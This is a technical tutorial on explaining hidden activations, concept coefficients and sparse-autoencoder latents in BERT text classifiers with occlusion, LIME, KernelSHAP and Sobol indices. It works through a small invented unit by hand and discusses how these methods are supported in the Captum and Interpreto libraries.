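# Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and Sobol indices for explaining activations inside text classifiers

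## Text classifiers, activations and token removal

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or a news article "world", "sports", "business" or "science". A neural network classifier computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between the text and the class. Some activations behave like detectors, with high values when a text contains something specific, such as sports statistics or a complaint, and values near zero otherwise. To check what a detector responds to, it helps to know which words in a given text raised its value. A token attribution gives each token (a word or a piece of a word) a score for how much it matters to the activation.

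Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and Sobol indices all compute token attributions by removing words from the text, running the network again and recording how the number of interest changes. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) classes methods of this kind as model-agnostic, because they treat the model as a black box and make no assumptions about its architecture. They are usually used to explain the classifier's final decision. For instance, *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python library whose perturbation-based methods are these four. By default, the library explains the class logit, which is the classifier's raw score for a class before conversion to a probability. The same arithmetic applies when an activation replaces the logit.

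### From text to class score

A sentiment classifier built on BERT, the encoder that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018), first splits a text into tokens. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces, so a common word is one token and a rare word breaks into several. The text "terribly boring film" yields three tokens if the vocabulary contains all three words whole. The software then adds a special classification token (CLS) at the front and a separator token at the end, which makes five.

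The model then converts each token into a vector of 768 numbers, called its embedding. The embedding is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token's identity, one for its position in the sequence, and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or second text when the input is a pair.

In the smaller of the two original models, which has 110 million parameters, the five vectors then pass through twelve layers. Inside each layer, self-attention computes a new vector for each position from the vectors at all positions, to the left and to the right. A small feed-forward network then expands each vector to 3,072 numbers and compresses it back to 768. Each layer therefore produces a hidden vector for every token. After the first layer, each hidden vector combines information from several words, so the vector at the position of "film" already contains some information about "boring".

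The classification head multiplies the final vector at the CLS position by a matrix with one row of 768 weights per class. The results are the class logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. In Google's released code, the CLS vector first goes through another small layer, the pooler, whose output is called the pooled vector. Other classifiers pool differently, for example by averaging the hidden vectors of all tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the whole computation from tokens to class probabilities as a single forward pass. Removal methods need a new forward pass for every altered text, so the number of passes is a natural measure of how much computation they require.

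The weights are trained in two stages. Devlin and colleagues first trained the network on books and Wikipedia, mainly to predict hidden words. To make a classifier, one adds the head and fine-tunes the network, which means training all parameters further on labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues warn that the CLS vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence before fine-tuning.

For the five tokens of the example, the twelve layers produce 5 × 12 × 768 = 46,080 numbers in their hidden vectors and another 184,320 inside the feed-forward networks before the model outputs two logits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* cites work by Behrendt and colleagues that describes the CLS vector as a poor bottleneck because it discards contextual information held in other tokens and intermediate layers. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) starts from a similar observation and explores classifiers that use the CLS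 vectors of several layers. An activation worth explaining may therefore be in another token's vector or an earlier layer.

### Neurons, concept coefficients and SAE latents

A neuron is a single unit of the network. Its activation is one of the 3,072 values inside a feed-forward network or, in looser usage, one coordinate of a hidden vector. Neurons are easy to read off but often hard to interpret, because many of them fire (take a high value) on inputs that have nothing obvious in common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as the reason for looking at other units.

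One alternative is a concept coefficient, the amount of a learned direction or pattern present in a hidden vector. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, obtain theirs by non-negative matrix factorization. They run many excerpts through a classifier, stack the resulting vectors as the rows of a matrix A, and look for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

A ≈ UWᵀ,

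with the squared error of the approximation as small as possible. Each column of W is a concept. The entry of U in row i and column j is the coefficient that states how much of concept j excerpt i contains. For a new text, W stays fixed and one solves only for the new coefficients. The factorization requires vectors without negative entries, which a layer ending in a function such as max(0, ·) provides.

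The other alternative is the latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network trained to rewrite hidden vectors with few active units. In the common form that *Latent Terms* (2026) sets out, an encoder turns a hidden vector a into a longer vector s with no negative entries, and a decoder turns s back into an approximation â. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ‖s‖₁,

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second, with a weight λ, penalises using many units at once. Each entry of s is one latent. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such a network on a BERT classifier of news topics. Theirs has 6,144 latents for hidden vectors of 768 numbers, and instead of a penalty it has a hard limit, so that only eight latents can fire on any one token. One of them fires on statistics from sporting events,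 and the classifier gives a high probability to "sports" on the texts where it does. Not all latents were so clean: some of the five doctoral students who tried the tool had doubts about the quality of the autoencoders, partly because some latents had no clear meaning.

The same trial revealed a difficulty relevant to attribution. The tool displayed the token on which each latent fired most strongly, along with a few surrounding tokens. A user who copied this snippet into the test box could get a different activation, because tokens outside the snippet had influenced the original value through self-attention. Showing where a latent fires can therefore mislead users about which words make it fire. Finding those words requires changing the text and measuring the activation again.

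### The split and the target

For this purpose it helps to cut the classifier in two. Write the classifier as

f(x) = c(h(x)),

where x is the text, h runs the network up to a chosen layer, and c does the rest. Jourdan and colleagues make the cut at the last embedding before the classification function. Poché and colleagues call the two parts the feature extractor and the predictor, let the user choose the layer, and recommend the vector at the CLS position for classification.

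The target g(x) is the single number to explain, read here from h(x). It may be the 212th coordinate of the CLS vector at layer 9, the coefficient of one concept, or the value of one latent. A latent, for instance, has a value at every token, so one must either fix a position or combine the values into one number. Kerrigan and colleagues take the maximum over the tokens when they relate a latent to the classifier's predictions. The definitions below hold for any choice of target.

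When the target is an activation, c is not used. In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan and colleagues remove words and measure the change in a concept coefficient, which requires only h. In a separate step, they perturb the coefficients and measure the effect on the class, which requires c. A token attribution for g covers only the first step, so it can show that "boring" increases a concept's coefficient without showing that the concept affects the predicted class.

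### Presence vectors and the response function

Suppose the text has d tokens, not counting the CLS and separator tokens, which are always kept. The presence vector z = (z₁, …, z_d) has zᵢ = 1 if token i is kept and zᵢ = 0 if it is removed. For "terribly boring film", the vector (1, 0, 1) represents "terribly film". The idea comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME and proposed a binary vector of present and absent words as a representation that people can understand, whatever input the classifier itself uses. The units can also be larger than tokens. Poché and colleagues score whole words by default because pieces of words are hard to interpret, and their library can also score sentences.

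A network cannot run on a list of ones and zeros, so each z needs a translation back into an input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the source of KernelSHAP, calls this translation a simplified input mapping, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) calls it a simplification function. Let x_z be the input that results. The response function is then

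v(z) = g(x_z),

the value of the target when only the tokens marked in z remain. With every entry of z equal to one, x_z is the original text and v(z) = g(x). For any other z the value depends on the replacement, meaning whatever fills the gap: nothing at all, a mask token, a vector of zeros, a sampled word. Two people who use different replacements are studying different functions v, even if the text, the network and the target are the same.

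Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give the general theory of such functions in *Explaining by Removing*. They require the value to depend only on the features that remain, and they point out that some popular procedures break this rule. For example, blurring a region of an image still leaves large shapes visible. They also show that three independent choices determine an explanation method of this family: how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the results into scores. They classify 26 methods by these choices, including occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP. All 26 examine a prediction or a loss rather than an activation inside the network, but because the choices are independent, replacing the prediction with g does not restrict how features are removed or how results are summarised.

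The function v has too many values to report in full, so it has to be summarized. Each token can be kept or removed, which gives 2^d presence vectors for d tokens. That is 8 for three tokens but more than a million for twenty, and each value requires a forward pass. A table of a million values would also explain nothing to a reader. All four methods instead use the values of v(z) for some choices of z to give each token a score. Occlusion removes tokens one at a time, LIME fits an additive model to many random removals, KernelSHAP divides the activation among the tokens by a rule from game theory, and Sobol indices divide up its variance. There is no single right way to score the tokens, since "how much a token matters" can mean several things when tokens interact.

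### A unit small enough to work by hand

The example from here on is the text "terribly boring film" together with an invented unit. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ mark the presence of "terribly", "boring" and "film". The unit computes

g = max(0, 2z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ − 2).

One can think of it as a neuron, or an SAE latent, that detects strong dislike of a film. It adds up weighted evidence from the words, subtracts a threshold of 2, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Three tokens give eight presence vectors, so the whole response function fits in a table.

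| Tokens kept | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | v(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| terribly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| boring | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| terribly boring | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| terribly film | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| boring film | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| terribly boring film | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Any two words together activate the unit, but no single word does. "Terribly" and "boring" each give 0 alone but 2 together, so giving each word one fixed contribution cannot reproduce all eight values. This is an interaction, meaning that the combined effect of several tokens differs from the sum of their separate effects. The unit's threshold causes the interaction here. Thresholds and similar nonlinearities occur throughout real networks, so even this small unit can show how the four methods differ.

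The weights 2, 2 and 1 describe the sum before the threshold, not the activation, so they can't simply be used as the scores. For a unit deep inside BERT, no such formula in terms of words is available. An experimenter has only the right-hand column of the table, or more often a small part of it.

The unit is invented so that every method can be worked through by hand, and it is simpler than any unit in a trained classifier. Its value depends only on which words are present, not on their order or on what replaces the missing ones, and it is zero for the empty text. A real activation would usually be nonzero even with every word removed, because the CLS and separator tokens would still pass through the layers.

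## What changes when an activation is explained instead of a class logit

All four methods can explain an activation instead of a class logit, but logits are unusually convenient to explain. Every text has a logit for each class, its value is almost never exactly zero, and a higher value always counts in favour of the class. Many activations lack at least one of these properties. The methods still return scores for these activations, but the scores may all be zero, or they may reflect a shift in position more than the loss of a word.

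### Possible targets

Here hₚⱼ(x) is coordinate j of the hidden vector at position p. The table lists the usual ways to get a single number g(x) from a layer, with the main difficulty of each.

| Target | g(x) | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron at one position | hₚⱼ(x) | Deleting tokens moves the position |
| Maximum over positions | maxₚ hₚⱼ(x) | The peak can jump to another token |
| Mean over positions | average of hₚⱼ(x) over p | Deleting any token changes the average |
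| Concept coefficient | entry k of the u ≥ 0 that minimises ‖h(x) − Wu‖² | Often zero, and it depends on the other concepts |
| SAE latent | entry k of the encoder's output | Zero on most texts |
| Projection on a probe direction | w·h(x) + b | The probe may pick up something the network never uses |
| Similarity to the original vector | ⟨h(x), h(x_z)⟩ for an altered text x_z | Large coordinates dominate |

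A probe is a linear classifier trained on hidden vectors to predict some property of the text, such as whether a review mentions the price. The projection of a hidden vector on the probe's weights is the target most like a class logit, because the logit is itself a projection of the final CLS vector on the weights for that class. The probe's training labels also fix which direction means "yes", whereas a raw coordinate of a hidden vector has no such labels.

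Whether to explain a neuron or latent at one position or pool its activations over the text depends on the question. The maximum works well when one firing is enough, as with a detector for sports statistics. For a property spread over the text, such as tone, the mean is more suitable.

A unit with a cleaner meaning may not have a more readable attribution. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) studied autoencoders designed to give each latent unit a separate meaning. The interpretability of a unit's attribution map seemed unrelated to how strongly the training had separated the units.

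### One number for a whole vector

Sometimes no single unit is of interest, and the question is which tokens gave the text its hidden vector as a whole. Crabbé and van der Schaar's answer starts from ordinary classification. Instead of explaining only the top class, one could compute the scores for every class and average them, weighting each class by its probability. They apply the same idea to hidden units, with each unit's own activation as its weight. If aᵢ(hⱼ) is the score of token i for unit j, the combined score is

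bᵢ = Σⱼ hⱼ(x) · aᵢ(hⱼ).

This looks expensive, since it needs a separate explanation for each unit. Many attribution methods are linear, however, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of targets equal the same weighted sum of the scores. For a linear method, bᵢ is simply the score of token i for the single target

g(x_z) = ⟨h(x), h(x_z)⟩,

the inner product between the original hidden vector and the vector of the altered text. The software computes h(x) once, keeps it fixed, and explains g like any other number. If the method's scores add up to the target minus a constant baseline, as Shapley values do, the combined scores add up to ‖h(x)‖² minus a constant.

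Occlusion and exact Shapley values are linear in the function they explain. LIME is also linear when it fits an ordinary or ridge regression to a fixed set of removals, but not when it first selects a subset of tokens. Sobol indices are not linear, because variance is a squared quantity. They can still explain g, but the indices for g are not a weighted sum of the units' indices.

The weights make sense for units that cannot go below zero, because an inactive unit gets weight zero and a strongly active one counts for more. But they also let units with large values dominate the score. Suppose the hidden vector of "terribly boring film" has only two coordinates. One is the invented unit from before, with value 3. The other detects the topic of cinema and equals 10 when "film" is present and 0 otherwise. The inner product of the full text with itself is 3² + 10² = 109. Removing "boring" lowers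 it to 3·1 + 10·10 = 103, a loss of 6. Removing "film" lowers it to 3·2 + 10·0 = 6, a loss of 103. If the second unit is divided by 10, the full text gives 10, and the losses become 6 for "boring" and 4 for "film". "Boring" now ranks above "film", although the network does the same thing in both cases.

Trained transformers often have a few coordinates with very large values, so it is safer to standardise each coordinate first by subtracting its mean over a reference set of texts and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights then reflect how unusual a value is for that unit. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that their scores do not change under certain symmetries of the hidden space, such as rotations, which preserve every inner product. Stretching a single axis changes some inner products, and in the example the stretch alone decided the ranking.

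Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) uses it to find texts that give a language model nearly the same activation, usually with a threshold of 0.85. As a target for removal, it ignores changes in the activation's length, so a removal that halves every coordinate leaves the cosine at 1. Cosine similarity also makes g nonlinear in h(x_z), so the shortcut above fails.

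Huang and Hahn measured similarity within subspaces learned from the activations rather than across the whole space. In one layer of GPT-2 Small, they found separate subspaces for the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic. If a classifier's hidden vectors mix information similarly, attributions based on whole-vector similarity combine credit for all of it. An inner product within one subspace would be a more specific target.

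### Units that stay at zero

A rectifier, max(0, ·), replaces negative values with zero. Rectified units output zero on most texts, and sparse ones output zero almost everywhere. Kerrigan and colleagues' autoencoder allows at most eight active latents per token, so the average latent is active on at most one token in 768. If a latent is zero on the original text and stays zero when words are removed, v is constant. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP then give every token a score of zero, and Sobol indices become zero divided by zero.

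The invented unit shows what gets lost. Raise its threshold from 2 to 6, so that

g = max(0, 2z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ − 6).

All eight presence vectors now give zero, but the pre-activation, the sum inside the brackets before the rectifier is applied, still varies. It is −1 for the full text, −2 without "film", and −3 without "boring" or without "terribly". All three words bring the unit closer to firing, and "film" has the smallest effect. The pre-activation can therefore be used as the target.

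With the original threshold of 2, the pre-activation differs from the output for only two of the eight texts. It is −2 for the empty text and −1 for "film" alone, and the rectifier turns both into 0. Fixed contributions of 2, 2 and 1 and a constant of −2 reproduce all eight pre-activations exactly, so explaining the pre-activation instead of the output also removes the interaction, on which the four methods disagree.

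Reading the pre-activation makes sense when the unit is silent and one wants to know how close it came to firing, or when removals silence it so often that nearly all recorded values are zero. Otherwise the output is the better choice, because later layers receive only the output. A token that moves the pre-activation from −5 to −3 leaves the output at zero, so it doesn't affect the rest of the classifier through that unit.

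Not every target has a pre-activation of this kind. BERT's feed-forward neurons use GELU, a smooth function that gives small negative values instead of exact zeros, so they are rarely completely flat. A concept coefficient can be exactly zero, but the zero comes from an optimisation that forbids negative entries. One could drop that restriction or project h(x) onto the concept's column of W, but either result would be a different quantity from the coefficient and would need a different name.

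JumpReLU autoencoders, one of the variants in Poché and colleagues' library, add another difficulty. Each latent stays at zero until the sum passes a learned threshold, then takes the sum's full value. A word with little influence on the sum can therefore switch a latent from 0 to, say, 1.5.

### Latents that compete

A top-k autoencoder computes a pre-activation for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so whether a latent fires depends on the others. For example, if k = 1 and the pre-activations are 3.0 for a dislike latent and 2.5 for a boredom latent, only the dislike latent fires. If removing "film" lowers dislike to 2.8 and raises boredom to 2.9, the dislike latent's activation falls from 3.0 to 0. "Film" gets credit for the full 3.0, although the latent's pre-activation dropped by only 0.2.

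Softmax similarly links class probabilities, so one class can lose probability because another gains it. Poché and colleagues say their library explains logits by default for this reason. For a top-k latent, the equivalent of the logit is the pre-activation, which other latents don't affect.

A useful target for studying the competition itself is the margin, which is the latent's pre-activation minus the k-th largest pre-activation among the other latents. The latent is selected when the margin is positive. In the example, removing "film" lowers the margin from 0.5 to −0.1. The dislike latent accounts for 0.2 of that drop and its rival for 0.4. Recording both pre-activations shows this split and needs no extra computation, because the encoder already computes them.

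Concept coefficients jointly reconstruct the hidden vector, so when two concepts have similar columns in W, a rise in one coefficient can also lower the other, though less abruptly.

During training, a batch top-k autoencoder selects the active latents across a whole batch of texts. If the experimenter leaves it in that mode when computing explanations, a latent's value depends on which other altered texts are in the batch, so v(z) is not a fixed function of z. Applying a fixed threshold at inference avoids this.

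### Units that respond to what is absent

Some units have a high activation because a concept is missing from the input. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit as encoding the absence of a concept, for a given input, if adding the concept to that input lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit needs only a negative weight from a detector of the concept and a positive contribution from somewhere else.

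Removal methods can score only the tokens that are there. Add a term for "not" to the invented unit:

g = max(0, 2z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ − 3n − 2),

where n = 1 if the text contains "not". On "terribly boring film" the unit has the value 3, partly because nobody wrote "not", and no set of removals from this text can reveal it. On "not a terribly boring film" the value is 0. Removing "not" raises it to 3, so "not" gets a score of −3 from occlusion.

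To detect when a unit encodes the absence of a feature, Hesse and colleagues compute attributions for the same unit on other inputs, including ones from other classes, and look for negative scores. They also search for inputs that minimise the unit's pre-activation. They tested both methods on a small hand-built network with one output that responds to left-to-right motion and is suppressed by motion in the opposite direction. Both methods showed the suppression, while ordinary attributions and the most strongly activating image patches did not. Hesse and colleagues warn that attributions can be noisy, so a negative score alone does not prove that a unit encodes an absence.

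Their experiments use image models, so we don't know how common such units are in text classifiers, though negation makes them plausible. The practical advice to include some texts where the unit is inactive and to keep the sign of the scores still applies, because explaining only the top-activating texts misses the words that turn a unit off. Sobol indices are a poor choice for finding these words because they have no sign.

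### Scale and sign

Differences between logits have a fixed meaning. If one class's logit exceeds another's by 1, softmax gives it e ≈ 2.7 times the probability. The scale of a hidden neuron's activation, however, is arbitrary. Multiplying a rectified neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the classifier's logits unchanged but makes every token attribution for that neuron ten times larger. Concept coefficients can be rescaled in the same way, because doubling a column of U and halving the matching column of W leaves the product UWᵀ unchanged.

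Scores need to be corrected for scale when comparing units, but not when looking at one unit on one text, because scale does not affect the ranking of those scores. There are three common-sense corrections, each suited to a different question.

- Dividing by the unit's standard deviation over a reference set of texts expresses a token's effect relative to the unit's usual variation. For a sparse latent, nearly all values in the set are zero, so a typical value among the texts where it fires is a better divisor.
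- Dividing by g(x) expresses the effect as a fraction of the activation on this text. Removing "boring" takes the original unit from 3 to 1, a loss of two thirds. The fraction becomes erratic when g(x) is close to zero.
- Multiplying an SAE latent's scores by the length of its decoder vector expresses the effect as a distance moved in the hidden space, which makes latents of the same layer comparable.

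Subtracting an average from g does not change scores computed from differences in v. Sobol indices are ratios of variances, so neither shifting nor rescaling changes them.

A rectified neuron or an SAE latent ranges from inactive to active, but a coordinate of a hidden vector can be just as informative at −4 as at +4, so the sign of its attribution scores can mislead. Suppose its value is −4 and removing "boring" brings it to −1. The difference g(x) − g(x without "boring") is −3, which looks like opposition even though "boring" pushed the coordinate towards the value being explained. Multiplying the scores by the sign of g(x) fixes this when zero is a meaningful midpoint. If the coordinate is usually around −6, then −4 is high for it, and the scores should instead be multiplied by the sign of its deviation from its average. The inner product of Crabbé and van der Schaar applies the sign of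 g(x) automatically, because it multiplies the difference by −4 and turns the −3 into +12.

### Positions that move

With its two special tokens, "terribly boring film" occupies positions 0 to 4: CLS, "terribly", "boring", "film" and the separator. A target at position 3 reads the vector of "film". Deleting "terribly" shifts everything after it one step to the left, so position 3 now holds the separator. The target may change a lot, but its two values come from different tokens, so the difference is a poor measure of the influence of "terribly".

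Deleting tokens doesn't move the CLS vector, which always stays at position 0. The software can follow any other token to its new position, unless that token is itself deleted, which leaves no vector to read. Replacing tokens instead of deleting them keeps the length and all positions fixed. If "film" is replaced, the vector at its position is the replacement's, which still contains information about the surrounding words.

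Pooling over positions also avoids the lookup, but it can distort the scores. Suppose a latent fires with value 6 on one of five tokens, so its mean is 1.2. Deleting an unrelated token raises the mean to 6/4 = 1.5, which gives that token a score of −0.3. Using the sum, or always dividing by the original length, avoids this problem. The maximum does not depend on length, but it can hide a word's contribution. If a latent reaches 5.0 on "boring" and 4.8 on "dull", removing "boring" lowers the maximum by only 0.2. When altered texts of different lengths share a batch, the shorter ones also contain padding, which the pooling must skip.

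### Shared and shortened forward passes

Explaining activations has a practical advantage over explaining logits one at a time. A single forward pass of an altered text computes every unit in the network, so the same passes serve any number of targets. With n altered texts and m units, the recorded values form an n × m matrix V. For a linear method the scores of all d tokens for all m units are

Φ = MV,

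where the d × n matrix M depends only on which tokens were present in each altered text. For occlusion, for instance, row i of M has a 1 for the original text, a −1 for the text without token i and zeros elsewhere. The software computes M once and applies it to every column.

With 100 altered texts, explaining each of the 6,144 latents of the news classifier's autoencoder separately would take 614,400 passes. Sharing the passes across all latents reduces this to 100. Encoding the hidden vectors adds little computation, because the encoder's matrix has about 4.7 million weights, compared with 7.1 million in one layer of BERT. Targets such as a maximum over positions or a cosine need an extra calculation for each altered text, but no extra passes. However, when the removals are random, all units share the same sample, so an unlucky sample distorts all their scores together.

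A forward pass can also stop at the layer being explained, because later layers don't affect its activations. In a twelve-layer BERT, stopping at layer 3 skips about three quarters of the computation, and stopping at layer 9 skips about one quarter.

All of this fits in a small wrapper that turns a chosen activation into a function from texts to numbers, which is all that a removal method needs:

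```
function make_target(model, layer, read):
    function g(altered_texts):
        H, real = run_to_layer(model, layer, altered_texts)
        # H: texts × positions × units
        # real: 1 for a token, 0 for padding
        return read(H, real)        # one number per text
    return g

# examples of read
neuron(H, real)     = H[:, 0, 211]      # 212th coordinate of CLS
latent(H, real)     = max of encode(H)[:, :, k] where real = 1
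similarity(H, real) = H[:, 0, :] · h_original

scores = attribution_routine(make_target(model, 9, latent), text)
```

To explain every unit at once, `read` returns all columns of H[:, 0, :] and the routine applies the same M to each.

### Library support

Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, already includes a version of this wrapper. Its *Algorithm Descriptions* divide its methods into primary attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributes to the model's output; neuron attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributes to one hidden neuron; and layer attribution, which scores how much each neuron in a layer contributes to the output. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion are listed only under primary attribution, and Sobol indices are not listed. Most of the neuron methods use gradients. The one based on removal is neuron feature ablation, which replaces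 each input feature with a reference value and measures the change in the neuron. In the source code, Captum defines a function that returns the chosen neuron's value and passes it to the ordinary feature ablation routine, as in the pseudocode. The same approach should work with Captum's LIME and KernelSHAP routines, which also require only a function that returns a number.

According to Captum's *Neuron Attribution* reference page, users can select a neuron by its index, by a range of indices or with a custom function. A range gives one attribution for the sum of those neurons, not a separate one for each. A custom function can compute a maximum over positions, an inner product or an SAE latent, but it must return one number per text. Explaining 768 neurons separately takes 768 calls, which repeat the same forward passes. The `attribute_to_neuron_input` option makes the routine read the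 layer's input instead of its output. If the layer is the rectifier, this input is the pre-activation.

Captum's defaults were not designed for text. They treat every number in the input as a separate feature and replace it with zero. If the input is a list of token IDs, this replaces each token with the token whose ID is 0, which is the padding token in BERT's original vocabulary. If the input is a set of embeddings, Captum zeroes each of a token's 768 numbers separately unless the user supplies a mask that groups them. In both cases the sequence length stays the same, so tokens keep their positions.

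The attribution methods in Interpreto, the library by Poché and colleagues, explain the model's output. Its API accepts classes or generated texts as targets and has no argument for a hidden unit. Each explanation perturbs the text, runs the model, and aggregates the results into scores. Only the second step would have to change to explain an activation, and users can write their own version of it. It may be simpler to wrap the classifier so that it outputs a layer's activations instead of its logits. The explanation for "class 211" would then be for unit 211. The setting that explains raw logits has to stay on, because a softmax would make each unit's value depend on the other, unrelated units.

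Interpreto also has a separate concept module, which learns concepts from activations and uses gradients to estimate their importance for the output. As of May 2026, the description of release 0.4.20 still listed input-to-concept attribution, in the style of *COCKATIEL*, as a future addition. The paper by Poché and colleagues describes a different feature as planned, which would let users apply the attribution methods to estimate how much each concept matters to the output.

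### Tokens that drive an activation and activations that drive the class

Asking which tokens drive an activation is different from asking which activations drive the class. Captum has separate methods for the two, called neuron attribution and layer attribution. One of its neuron methods, conductance, mixes them by using gradients to trace how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given neuron.

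In a BERT classifier that reads only the CLS vector from the last layer, that layer's hidden vectors at all other positions have no effect on the logits. An attribution method can still correctly identify which words drive a neuron at one of those positions, even though the neuron does not affect the decision.

Even when a unit affects the class, multiplying each word's score for the unit by the unit's score for the class can mislead. Suppose the rest of the network turns the invented unit g into a class logit of max(0, g − 2). For "terribly boring film", g = 3 and the logit is 1. Removing "boring" lowers g by 2 and removing "film" lowers it by 1, but either removal lowers the logit to 0, so the two words matter equally to the class. Setting g to 0 also lowers the logit by 1. Splitting that drop in proportion to each word's effect on g wrongly gives "film" half as much credit for the logit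 as "boring".

To measure how much "boring" affects the class through this unit, we first run the text without "boring" and record the unit's value, which is 1. We then run the original text again with the unit set to 1 and everything else left as it was. The logit falls from 1 to 0. In a real classifier, this drop would usually differ from the effect of deleting the word, because "boring" also affects the class through other units.

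## Occlusion removes one token at a time

Occlusion scores a token by how much the target falls when that token alone goes missing from the text. In terms of the response function, the score of token i is

φᵢ = v(1, …, 1, …, 1) − v(1, …, 0, …, 1),

where the zero is in position i and every other token stays in place. A positive score means that the token raised the activation. A negative score means that it held the activation down.

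For the invented unit and the text "terribly boring film", this takes four runs of the network.

| Token removed | Text that remains | v(z) | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | terribly boring film | 3 | |
| terribly | boring film | 1 | 2 |
| boring | terribly film | 1 | 2 |
| film | terribly boring | 2 | 1 |

The scores are 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5. The activation is 3 for the full text and 0 for the empty text, so the scores add up to more than the total change in activation.

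### Why the scores add up to too much

Removing the words one after another, without putting any back, produces falls in activation that add up to the original value of 3. Removing "terribly" lowers the activation from 3 to 1, then removing "boring" lowers it from 1 to 0, and removing "film" changes nothing more. Occlusion puts "terribly" back before it removes "boring", so it measures a fall of 2 for "boring" instead of 1. Part of the activation needs both words, and occlusion counts the loss of that part once for each word.

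The double counting can be worked out exactly by splitting v into contributions from groups of words. No single word contributes anything. "Terribly" and "boring" contribute 2 as a pair, and each of them contributes 1 as a pair with "film". The pairs add up to 4, but the full text gives 3, so the group of all three words contributes −1. Removing a word destroys the contribution of every group that contains it. Occlusion therefore counts each pair twice and the group of three words three times:

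2 × (2 + 1 + 1) + 3 × (−1) = 5.

If m(S) is the contribution of a group S of |S| words, the occlusion scores add up to Σ |S| · m(S). This total equals the change from the empty text to the full text when every word contributes separately, and otherwise only by coincidence.

The weighted sum of the words is 5, and the unit subtracts a threshold of 2, so its output is 3. Removing any one word leaves the sum above the threshold, so the output falls by that word's full weight. The occlusion scores therefore equal the weights 2, 2 and 1. They add up to 2 more than the output because no word's score includes the threshold.

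That only works while the unit stays active. With a threshold of 4 instead of 2, the full text gives 1 and every two-word text gives 0. All three words then get a score of 1, although "film" has half the weight of the others. If a target can't go below zero, no occlusion score can exceed the activation itself. When a unit is only weakly active, several words can tie at this maximum, and their scores no longer show which has the most influence.

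### Feature maps in image classifiers

The standard reference for occlusion is *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Zeiler and Fergus applied the method to images, for an activation as well as for a class. They slid a grey square across a photograph and ran the network at each position, recording the probability of the correct class and the total activity of one feature map, a grid of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. They chose the map in the fifth layer that responded most strongly to the unaltered photograph.

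On a photograph of a Pomeranian, the feature map responded to the dog's face, and covering the face lowered both the map's activity and the probability of "pomeranian". The map and the class depended on different regions in two other photographs. On a picture of a car, the map responded to the lettering, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. On a picture with several objects, the map responded to faces, while the class depended on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many feature maps, not just the strongest one. Three photographs are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that occlusion scores for the class can't replace occlusion scores for the activation, even when the activation is the strongest in its layer.

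The same paper also uses occlusion on whole hidden vectors. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in five photographs of dogs. For each unit, they noted whether this raised or lowered its activation, then compared these signs between photographs. In layer 5, the signs disagreed less for an eye or the nose (0.067 to 0.079 on their measure) than for random regions (0.107). In layer 7, the difference nearly vanished (0.068 to 0.069 for the face parts and 0.073 for random regions). One could run a similar experiment on text by removing "not" from many reviews and looking for units whose activation consistently rises.

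*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) places occlusion in a family of methods that modify the input and measure the change in the output or in an intermediate layer. These methods treat all layers before the layer of interest as a black box, so applying occlusion to text instead of images only requires changing how part of the input is removed.

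### Omission scores for sentence vectors

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, removed words from image captions and measured how far the caption's hidden vector moved. Their network, Imaginet, reads a caption word by word and updates a hidden vector after each word. It has two separate pathways. The visual pathway predicts features of the image that the caption describes, and the textual pathway predicts the next word. In both, the vector at the end of the caption, h_end, represents the whole caption S. The omission score of word i is

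omission(i, S) = 1 − cos(h_end(S), h_end(S without i)).

This is ordinary occlusion with cosine similarity to the original vector as the target. The 1 in the formula is the full caption's similarity to itself.

In the earlier example with two hidden units, "Terribly boring film" had the hidden vector (3, 10), where the second unit detects the topic of cinema. Removing "boring" changes the vector to (1, 10). The first unit loses two thirds of its activation, but the vector points in almost the same direction, so the omission score is only 0.02. Removing "film" instead gives (2, 0) and a score of 0.71. Because the omission score describes the vector as a whole, it can be a poor guide to any one unit. It also can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered an activation.

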